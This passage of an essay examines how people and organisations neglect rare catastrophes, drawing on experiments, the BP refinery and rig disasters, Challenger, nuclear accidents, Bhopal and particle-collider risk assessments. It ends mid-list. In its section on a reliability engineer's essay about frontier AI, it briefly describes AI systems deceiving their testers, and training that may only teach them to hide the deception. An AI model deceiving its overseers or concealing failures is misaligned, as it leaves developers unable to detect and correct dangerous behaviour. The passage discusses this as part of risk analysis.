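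After a disaster, the players no longer treated the villages alike. Of those whose first disaster was widespread, 52% left the village, compared with 28% of those whose first disaster was small. (The paper prints 72% and 52%, but the figures given here are calculated from its counts.) The players' own losses were the same in both cases, so the wider destruction seems to have made the difference. This is the opposite of impact neglect, but there is another explanation. After a small disaster, most of the village is still standing, and 35% of the players moved to another house there instead of leaving.

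The alarm didn't last. In the round after their first disaster, 70% of players changed house, but only 25% moved in the round after that. Nearly a third of all players suffered three or more disasters, so they must have kept going back. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* reports the related result that people don't always learn to avoid actions that rarely cause harm, even when the harm is severe and someone has warned them.

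### Managers who were lucky

A near miss should be an ideal lesson because it provides information about a disaster without the damage. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations often waste this lesson because they count near misses as successes.

In their first study, students and people who worked for NASA assessed the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission, who had skipped an important review because of schedule pressure. Some read that the mission went well. Others read that a design problem appeared after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because it happened to be favorably aligned with the sun. A third group read that the alignment was unfavorable and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the unlucky one, although the manager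 had made the same decisions each time. An employer who judges managers this way will promote some whose methods will later cause a disaster.

In further experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive through a storm that might wreck it. All of them received data on the chance of failure, and some also learned that the rover had come through such conditions before. Those who knew this chose to drive more often. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that a near miss lowers the risk people feel without necessarily lowering the risk they calculate.

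Whether the drivers made a mistake depends on how firmly they should have believed the stated odds. If the chance of failure is definitely 25%, three safe trips change nothing. But if it is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, three safe trips are much more probable at 10%, so the sensible estimate falls from 25% to about 17%. Some reassurance is then justified, but not when the near miss also exposes a weakness. If an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail, and engineers believe each fails once in 100 times, they should expect an accident once in 10,000 times. If the first safeguard then fails three times in 30, its failure rate looks more like 1 in 10 and an accident looks about ten times as likely as they thought, even though none has happened yet.

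Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tried to explain why some near misses make people complacent and others make them act. They use "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute rescues. Their participants considered whether to evacuate before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and what an oil rig should do as a dangerous storm approached.

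People's precautions depended on how they interpreted the earlier escape. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur took it as a sign of resilience, underestimated the next hazard and took fewer precautions, while those who saw a disaster that almost happened felt vulnerable and took more. The same storm can support both interpretations. A householder whose roof survived may conclude that the house is strong, until he notices that a falling tree missed the bedroom by a metre. Managers may have taken earlier warnings as signs of resilience before the *Challenger* and Deepwater Horizon disasters.

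This distinction may explain why near misses made players in the village game slightly more careful. The game showed neighbours' houses hit by a disaster as black squares on a map, so players could easily see how close the damage had come. When a disaster hit their neighbours but not them, the share of players who moved house rose by 14 percentage points after a widespread disaster and 8 after a small one. When it hit their own house, the share rose by 53 and 45 points respectively. A disaster in another village had no detectable effect.

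### Floods beyond memory

The geographer Robert Kates found that people on flood plains treat past floods as an upper limit. For *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), he interviewed people in LaFollette, Tennessee, and several other American towns about the floods they had known and those they expected. He wrote that they "appear to be very much prisoners of their experience".

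If the climate and the river don't change, a resident who treats the worst flood of the last 20 years as an upper limit has a 50% chance of seeing a worse one in the next 20. On rivers where flood losses are heavy-tailed, the new record loss may be many times the old one.

Kates's interviews can't establish how much of this is due to bias. People who worry about floods may already have moved away, leaving calmer residents for him to interview. Some of the people he interviewed may have known that a greater flood was possible but lacked the money to prepare for it.

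Kates returned to the subject with Ian Burton and Gilbert White in *The Environment as Hazard* (1978), where they found that dams and levees can increase average flood damage. This may happen because residents judge the risk from a small sample of years. If a town floods in one year out of ten on average, only 12% of residents will go 20 years without seeing a flood. If a levee reduces this to one year in a hundred, 82% will. With no flood to remember, they may build in places their parents avoided. Average yearly damage rises if the damage per flood grows more than tenfold.

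Normalcy bias is a separate error, such as seeing floodwater enter your house and still expecting an ordinary evening. The players who moved back to the dangerous villages don't clearly show either error, because they knew the odds and may have liked the gamble.

A very large disaster can also distort people's sense of smaller ones. Newell notes that after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, residents of unaffected areas became less concerned about the wave heights that would warrant evacuation. Perhaps the enormous waves on the news made a three-metre wave seem minor, although it can easily kill. This fits the theory that people rank a new loss against the ones they remember, and it means experience of a catastrophe doesn't automatically make people more careful.

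### No second sample

The losses in these experiments were tiny. The big loss in the Technion study was worth 64 cents. A disaster in the village game cost players about 50 to 75 Australian cents, and they had up to 400 rounds to recover. Someone who takes a chance with 64 cents might not take the same chance with his house, let alone with everybody's life. The events weren't very rare either. The least likely outcome had a probability of 2.5% in the Technion study and 1% in the village game, far above the 1 in a million that regulators discuss.

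It is also unclear which half of the findings applies to an irreversible accident. Nobody has experienced the end of civilisation, so people know of it only from descriptions, and people who learn about rare events that way tend to give them too much weight. But the operators of a dangerous technology also experience many days without an accident, and those days may gradually influence them more than the warning does. On this reasoning, the public would overreact while the operators became complacent, much as a parent and a doctor might disagree about a vaccine. None of these experiments tested that prediction on an irreversible accident.

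People can't learn from more experience how likely a failure is if it would kill every possible observer. The share of people who have never seen such a failure stays at 100% as long as anyone is alive to ask, whether the yearly chance is 1% or 14%. By contrast, a flood-plain resident who waits long enough will see a bigger flood, and a company with a hundred plants will learn its failure rate.

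## Records of industrial accidents

A company with a hundred plants can pool its accident records, but they will mislead it about the risk of a disaster if they mostly count other kinds of accident. In an oil refinery, most recorded injuries concern occupational safety, which covers accidents such as falls and cuts. Their number can drop while process safety, the prevention of accidents such as fires and explosions, gets worse. After two disasters five years apart, official investigators concluded that BP had paid more attention to occupational safety than to process safety.

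### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. According to a 2007 report by the independent US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system displayed 7.9 feet and a second alarm did not sound. Liquid then overflowed and shot out of a stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosions and fires killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, injured 180 other people and cost more than $1.5 billion. BP had placed some of the trailers 121 feet from the drum beneath the stack.

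The BP refinery had a very low injury rate, but this rate does not measure severity. It is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses in a year per 100 full-time workers. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, leaves deaths out of its version. BP included them but counted a death as one case, the same as an injury, so a site with one more death and one fewer sprain would have reported the same rate.

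BP also tied bonuses to the injury rate, which was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus formula for 2003 and 2004. Safety counted for a tenth of the bonus and costs for half. Staff completed 95% of their follow-up tasks on process safety in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and the site's process safety manager noted that the decline followed BP's decision to drop task completion from the formula. From 2002 to 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 a year to 607.

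In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a visiting BP chief executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". A ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire that March, and a contractor had fallen to his death in May. In September, hot water and steam fatally burned two more workers. BP still raised bonuses at the site. The clearest evidence in the CSB's report that the injury record changed a decision comes from BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining, who said that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

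The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which created a "false sense of confidence". The panel was instructed not to assign blame or look for the causes of the explosion, so its finding is about how BP managed its refineries in general.

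In a presentation in August 2004, the process safety manager came close to describing impact neglect. He told plant managers that process accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent, although their consequences were high. Such accidents had already caused $136 million of losses at Texas City that year, more than 90% of the total for all of BP's refineries. OSHA similarly overlooked the risk of these accidents because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

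Many people at the refinery were thinking about a catastrophe. Consultants who surveyed the workforce in late 2004 reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and a feeling that managers worried too much about seat belts. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably die at the site within 12 to 18 months. In August 2004, BP's head office had issued guidance for estimating the likelihood and effects of accidents with multiple deaths. The Baker panel explains that this guidance used average accident frequencies for the whole industry, so a badly maintained unit would look as safe as a well-maintained one.

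Cost-cutting is another possible explanation. The CSB blames years of it, including a 25% budget cut that BP sought for 2005, though the Baker panel lacked the information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. The consultants observed that managers could put off maintenance because the consequences might come later, when someone else was in charge. A manager who reasons this way may still know exactly how bad an explosion would be.

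### The visit to the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Eleven people died. The government estimated that the well leaked nearly five million barrels of oil, about 19 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled.

Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon on the day it exploded, partly to praise the crew for having no lost-time incidents (injuries that keep someone off work). Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* puts the record at seven years. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that Cheryl MacKenzie, an investigator for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, where contractors had just returned from a lunch celebrating their own injury record when the refinery exploded.

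The record may well have been deserved. A crew can be excellent at preventing falls and crushed fingers and still lose control of a well, because preventing a blowout takes different equipment and skills. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill drew the same distinction between occupational and process safety. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) points to a lack of written procedures at the well and a gap between how managers imagined the work and how the crew did it, neither of which would show up in a count of injuries.

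The rig had also had a warning on 8 March 2010, when its crew responded late to signs of a "kick", an unwanted flow of fluid or gas into the well. According to CSB slides on the accident, BP investigated only the geology, to lose less drilling time. Transocean apparently changed nothing as a result. On another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, oil and gas had reached the rig floor, but nothing ignited and the crew sealed the well. Transocean wrote an advisory about the incident but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

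The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported both companies' responses to the CSB's early findings. Transocean said it was "gratified" that the investigators had recognised its commitment to personal safety, and it promised to review any recommendations on process safety. BP said it had made substantial changes since the accident.

Both stories are memorable for the irony of a celebration cut short, but they prove little. Investigators write reports about rigs that explode, not about the many rigs with excellent injury records and no blowout. Finding out whether a low injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of disaster requires comparing injuries and disasters across many workplaces.

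### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that minor and major accidents rise and fall together is old. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many inferred that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

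Accident counts form a triangle wherever severe accidents are rarer than mild ones, whether or not the two kinds have the same causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 falls and cuts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. The expected deaths per year are 0.01 from the falls and cuts and 0.02 from the explosion. If the managers halve the falls and cuts, the injury rate drops by about 50%, but expected deaths drop by only a sixth, from 0.03 to 0.025.

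Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check Heinrich's original ratio because his files have not survived. Manuele had also cited American insurance figures from 1999 to 2003, when the frequency of injury claims under $2,000 fell by 34% but that of claims above $50,000 fell by only 7%. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found in 1998 that years with fewer reported accidents in Finnish construction tended to have more deaths.

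Some of this may reflect differences in reporting rather than safety. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reporting of injuries. It suspected that companies were underreporting injuries. Workers have a reason to hide minor injuries if their firm rewards low injury rates, but deaths are hard to hide.

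Some evidence does support Heinrich's view. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death later. This finding is useful for predicting single deaths, which is roughly what Heinrich had in mind, but it doesn't establish that falls predict explosions.

The triangle also makes more sense if everything in it is the same type of accident. A small gas leak and a large explosion, for example, can both begin with a corroded pipe. Before the Texas City explosion, flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight serious incidents, of which BP and the previous owner, Amoco, investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. A manager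 who counted overfilled towers instead of minor injuries would have had good reason to worry. The process safety expert Trevor Kletz, whom the CSB quotes, had been telling companies for years that the lost-time rate does not measure process safety.

### Challenger and a misjudged likelihood

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* involved a different mistake from these cases, although it is sometimes grouped with them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman observed that, by management's estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose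 only one.

Everyone in this dispute recognized how much harm a failure would do. With seven people on board, the engineers' estimate of the probability of failure implies 0.07 expected deaths per flight, and management's implies 0.00007. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from their different probabilities.

The flight record before the *Challenger* accident could hardly have settled whether the engineers or management had estimated the risk correctly. The accident happened on the 25th shuttle mission. The chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely was 79% at the engineers' estimated rate of loss and 99.98% at management's, so those 24 successes favoured management's estimate only slightly. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% at the engineers' rate and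 about one in a million at management's.

The damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, was better evidence. Hot gas had damaged them on seven earlier flights. On one flight it had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and some at NASA took this to mean that the ring had a "safety factor of three", since it would have failed only if the gas had gone all the way. Feynman replied that if a bridge is not supposed to crack at all, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor. NASA's managers had treated survival as a success, much as people did in the near-miss experiments.

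The night before *Challenger* took off at 36°F, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather would stiffen the seals, but they looked mainly at earlier flights with damaged seals. The commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights as well. It found that seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

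Feynman suggested that management may have given the low figure at least partly to assure the government of NASA's perfection and keep the money coming.

### When a few accidents account for most of the cost

Total losses are hard to estimate from typical accidents if the losses are heavy-tailed. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette collected the costs of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents. The two most expensive, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 put together.

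They also found that the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, while the costliest accidents became even costlier. An engineer who tracked only the median would have seen improvement during the period when the industry had its two worst disasters.

For the period after 1979 they fitted a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for heavy-tailed quantities:

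P(cost > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest cost to which the formula applies, and α was between 0.5 and 0.6. If α is 0.55, an accident that costs at least ten times as much is only about 3.5 times rarer. Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and if the formula held for arbitrarily large costs, the expected loss would be infinite. Under the tolerability curves that regulators use for deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be at least ten times rarer.

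No public register lists every nuclear accident with its cost, so the researchers had to assemble their own from scattered reports, which probably miss many minor events. The costs combine property damage, clean-up, evacuation and a money value for lives lost, and estimates for the largest accidents vary enormously. Some of the cost depends on how governments respond. Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management, argued in 2017 that the radiation at Fukushima did not justify moving people away permanently. If he is right, some of the recorded cost came from people overreacting to a frightening accident, and the heavy tail is partly a result of that overreaction.

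Costs would still be concentrated in Chernobyl and Fukushima even if the estimates were fairly far off. If the two accidents had cost only half the estimate, they would still account for about 71% of the total. The smaller accidents would need to have cost five times the recorded amount to match those two. The value of α is less certain because it depends heavily on two events, and predictions about accidents larger than Chernobyl are even less certain.

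### A scale that stops at 7

The International Atomic Energy Agency and its partners rate nuclear accidents on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island is rated level 5. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated level 7, although Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much radioactivity as Fukushima.

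Level 7, the highest on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, begins at a release equivalent to "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels of iodine-131, the radioactive isotope used for comparison. If the threshold were 50,000 and each further level were ten times higher, level 8 would begin at 500,000 and level 9 at 5 million. Japanese authorities initially estimated Fukushima's release at 370,000 to 630,000, which would put it at the top of level 7 or the bottom of level 8. Chernobyl, at about 5.2 million, would just reach level 9. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used cost instead in an earlier version of their paper, and calculated that Fukushima belonged at level 11.

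The International Nuclear Event Scale stops at 7, so an accident that made a continent uninhabitable would get the same rating as Chernobyl. This cap isn't necessarily a sign of impact neglect, because the International Atomic Energy Agency designed the scale to tell the public quickly how serious an event is. A resident deciding whether to leave doesn't need to distinguish a 7 from a 9. But the levels are misleading when used to measure harm. A researcher who averaged them would treat Chernobyl as only two steps worse than Three Mile Island, although it released vastly more radioactivity. In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed an open-ended scale, like those for earthquakes, to avoid this problem.

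### Bhopal, and what the survivors could change

The deadliest accident at an industrial plant was probably the one at Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide factory and drifted over the city. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths. Other estimates, which include people who died of their injuries in later years, exceed 15,000. Hundreds of thousands more were injured.

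Human extinction would kill between half a million and two million times as many people as the Bhopal gas leak, depending on the estimate of Bhopal's death toll. Even an engineer who knows the whole history of industrial accidents has no example close to that scale. Many Bhopal survivors' lungs and eyes never recovered, but outsiders could investigate the leak, and the chemical industry responded by founding the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which writes guidelines for preventing such disasters.

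The other industries also survived and changed their rules. NASA redesigned the booster joints and flew again in 1988. BP restricted where its refineries could put trailers. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, American regulators had tried under several administrations to require documented safety management systems from offshore companies, but industry opposition blocked the requirement until September 2010, five months after the blowout.

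Learning from accidents was slow even when there were survivors to do it. BP belonged to the Center for Chemical Process Safety but still had the Texas City explosion and, five years later, the Deepwater Horizon disaster. British investigators had already told the company, after a series of accidents in 2000 at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, that injury figures were not a reliable measure of the risk of a major accident. The CSB found that BP's leaders passed the lessons on but did not make sure that anyone acted on them.

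The BP refinery at Toledo, Ohio, had the worst results in a survey by the Baker panel. There, 54% of operators disagreed that managers backed process safety with actions and not just slogans, compared with 29% at Texas City and 12% at Cherry Point, Washington. In 2022 a release of flammable naphtha at Toledo killed two workers. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that accident with Texas City. The operators' doubts deserved attention, although one fire 16 years after the survey doesn't prove that the survey predicted it.

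Industrial accidents are an imperfect analogy for an irreversible accident, mainly because an industry can learn slowly and still survive a second and third accident. An irreversible accident would leave no chance to learn from it, but people might also be much more careful if they believed they had no second chance. These records show how organisations overlook a rare disaster, but they can't show how people would behave under that belief.

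### AI research on a refinery's risk matrix

A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil applied the industry's methods to AI in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, but the essay represents only its author's views.

Engineers rank dangers with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. They place each danger in a box, and the box's colour determines how urgently they act. The essay estimates that a well-run refinery will routinely accept a single hazard with up to about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person in a year, similar to an average American's chance of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts more risk in crewed spaceflight, up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, and the actual rate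 is closer to 1%.

For AI, the essay takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses a likelihood of 5% to 10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. That falls outside the usual grid, so the author draws a larger one. The author admits that the comparison is rough, because it compares the total risk from a whole field with the yearly risk from one piece of equipment and leaves out the benefits of AI. Spreading the 5% over a century partly corrects for the first difference but still leaves four million expected deaths a year, compared with 0.0001 for the refinery hazard.

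The need for a larger grid reflects a known fault in risk matrices. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. If the worst category is "multiple deaths", Texas City and human extinction go in the same row, and an official could fill in the grid correctly without noticing the difference.

The essay's most useful idea may be its distinction between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre while driving on it, but does not notice a flat spare until it is needed. The silent alarm at Texas City was a hidden failure. AI developers run tests in which a system could deceive them, and if it does, they can see and study the failure. If they then train it to pass those tests, they may only teach it to hide the deception. The small failures would disappear from the record while their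 cause remained, much as sprains disappear from a company's records when it pays people not to report them.

The essay also claims that a mature industry would halt at once if it faced a risk this large. The oil industry's records make that hard to believe. BP's managers had a written warning that the Texas City refinery would probably kill someone, and they started the tower with instruments they knew were faulty. The essay concedes in a footnote that companies will try everything, "often including motivated reasoning", before they shut down a plant. Oil companies have better methods than AI companies for measuring a large danger, but they may not always act on the results.

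Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion can reject the conclusion without rejecting the method. The author's own estimate is far above 5%, and accident records can't settle which estimate is right, since nobody has built a superintelligent machine. The author guesses that an international ban would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in making AI safe would reduce it by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, or 400,000 to four million expected deaths. Refinery engineers call the risk that remains after all precautions the "residual risk", and report it to the people who decide whether to go ahead. The author knew of no major AI company that had published such a figure.

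## Scientists' assessments of accidents that could end everything

There are no records of world-ending accidents to study. In a few cases, though, scientists have had to decide whether an experiment could cause an accident with no obvious limit to the damage, and they left accounts of their reasoning. These scientists were unusually careful. In each case someone had raised the alarm and done a calculation, so the cases can't show how often researchers overlook such a danger altogether.

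### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they hit each other hard enough to fuse. During the Second World War, American physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might start fusion reactions that would spread through the whole atmosphere. This could happen only if the reactions heated the air faster than it lost energy, for example as radiation.

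By most accounts, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942, and Hans Bethe soon calculated that the reactions would die out. Emil Konopinski was also there, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of early fusion research. In 1946, he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the report that people usually cite on the subject, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The first bomb test had taken place a year earlier, so whoever approved it must have relied on earlier calculations.

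The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) finds the report's arguments convincing in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Konopinski and his co-authors concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was less likely still. They thought hydrogen in steam from the oceans was even less dangerous. They gave no numerical estimate of the risk, but conceded a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in some more complicated way. Because their argument had no satisfactory experimental basis, they considered further work highly desirable.

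In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. She reported that he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through a colleague, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because he never corrected her. But one magazine interview 14 years after the test is weak evidence that anyone accepted those odds at the time.

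If Compton had such a limit, it was not careless. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed roughly that many people every six hours. Someone who counted only people alive at the time could accept the risk for a weapon that might end the war a day sooner, but someone who also counted future generations would want a far lower limit.

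The physicists took a far-fetched danger seriously in the middle of a war because of the harm it would do if it were real, so it is hard to accuse them of neglecting severity. It is fairer to criticize the secrecy of the work, which kept independent physicists from checking it for mistakes.

### What the Moon's survival can prove

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). RHIC smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet absorbed nearby nuclei and grew, it might eventually convert the whole Earth into strange matter.

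A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if several conditions all held. Strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to exist, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. A strangelet would then have to survive being slowed down by ordinary matter and go on to fuse with nuclei. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that a strangelet that decayed quickly or had a positive charge would be harmless. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to reject the first three conditions. But Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson argued in *Nature* that repeating the word "unlikely" isn't enough when the whole Earth is at stake.

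Two groups therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend entirely on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding violently with the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago. Wit Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the danger for Brookhaven, used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on the risk at RHIC. Arnon Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used stars instead. If collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, these would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

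Both groups calculated bounds, meaning the highest risk the evidence allowed. Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population at the time, about six billion. The table gives the bounds for ten years of operation, using the revised version of Busza's paper.

| Review | Highest chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Busza, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
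| Dar, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent thinks no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad. Yet Dar and colleagues called their 1 in 50 million bound "safe and stringent". Busza and colleagues originally gave bounds ten times weaker than those in the table, including a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, and wrote that these left "a comfortable margin of error".

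For any one person, a 1 in 50 million chance of an accident that kills everyone is about the same risk as a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Few people worry about a risk that small, but the comparison leaves out the number of deaths, since a shark attack kills only one person.

Kent's figures are upper limits on how many people RHIC could be expected to kill, not estimates. If the standard theory is right, the true risk is zero. Kent argues that a bound can reassure people by itself only if they would still be willing to go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

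### A mistake about probability

The physicists also misread their own bounds. Dar and colleagues said it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, or 50 million ten-year runs. If each run carried a risk of 1 in 50 million, their bound, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

Kent later offered a guess about how Busza and colleagues had gone wrong. Let n be the number of dangerous strangelets that cosmic rays should have made on the Moon over its lifetime. Then:

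chance that the Moon survives = e^(−n)

On the most cautious assumptions in their first version, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, n would be about 10,000, and the Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster at RHIC. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, n would be only 1, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size, which is still far too high to accept.

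This was an error about likelihood, so it doesn't by itself show that the physicists gave too little weight to the loss. The reaction of Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, comes closer to showing that. *New Scientist* quoted him as calling it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That sounds very much like impact neglect, although a physicist who was sure on theoretical grounds that the risk was zero might also object to any calculation that produced 120 deaths.

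After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases, declined to decide what limit would be acceptable, and rested their case mainly on theory. Kent accepts the revision as a scientific correction but not as a public one. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reauthorise the experiments on the basis of the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

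### How small would be small enough?

Kent also compared the bounds with Britain's rules for nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. The accidents it had in mind might typically kill about five people, so the rule allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year. To meet the same standard, the risk of an accident that kills all six billion people on Earth would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 a year. If ten billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^17 future lives. Counting those lowers the limit to about 1 in 10^22.

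These limits are stricter than the British line for industrial accidents extended to the world's population (1 in 10^12), and the lower one is close to the Dutch line. They also have the same defect, because it is doubtful that anyone could prove an experiment met them. Kent replies that nobody has seriously tried. He thinks further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the bounds for RHIC considerably. He wants society to agree on acceptable limits beforehand, and experts with no stake in an experiment to help assess it.

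The laboratories did have a stake in the assessments, though it could favor either conclusion. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that CERN might have gained from a delay at its American rival. That makes the CERN group's reassurance a little more credible, but CERN was also planning similar collisions, which gave it a reason to find them safe.

Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent puts the natural risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Dar's main bound works out at 1 in 500 million a year, within that range, but Busza's most cautious bound is 1 in a million and clearly fails. Kent rejects the test anyway, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify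 those deaths by pointing out that natural deaths are far more common.

He takes the argument from benefits more seriously. If RHIC had even a small chance of leading to a discovery that saved a great many lives, that might outweigh a tiny chance of disaster. But this would be a reason to accept the risk, whereas the reviewers had claimed the risk was negligible.

### The stronger arguments that came later

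*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how later work improved the case for safety. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that past survival is flawed evidence of safety, since nobody would be left to observe a planet that such a disaster had destroyed. They instead used the time at which the Earth formed. If planets were usually destroyed early, most observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but ours formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in 10^12 a year.

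With six billion people, that bound allows 0.006 expected deaths a year, or 0.06 over a ten-year run. This easily meets Kent's test that a negligible risk should cause well under one expected death, but it exceeds his limit based on nuclear waste.

The next dispute was about CERN's much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and whether it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008 with a series of arguments, each of which would help if the previous one failed:

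- Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
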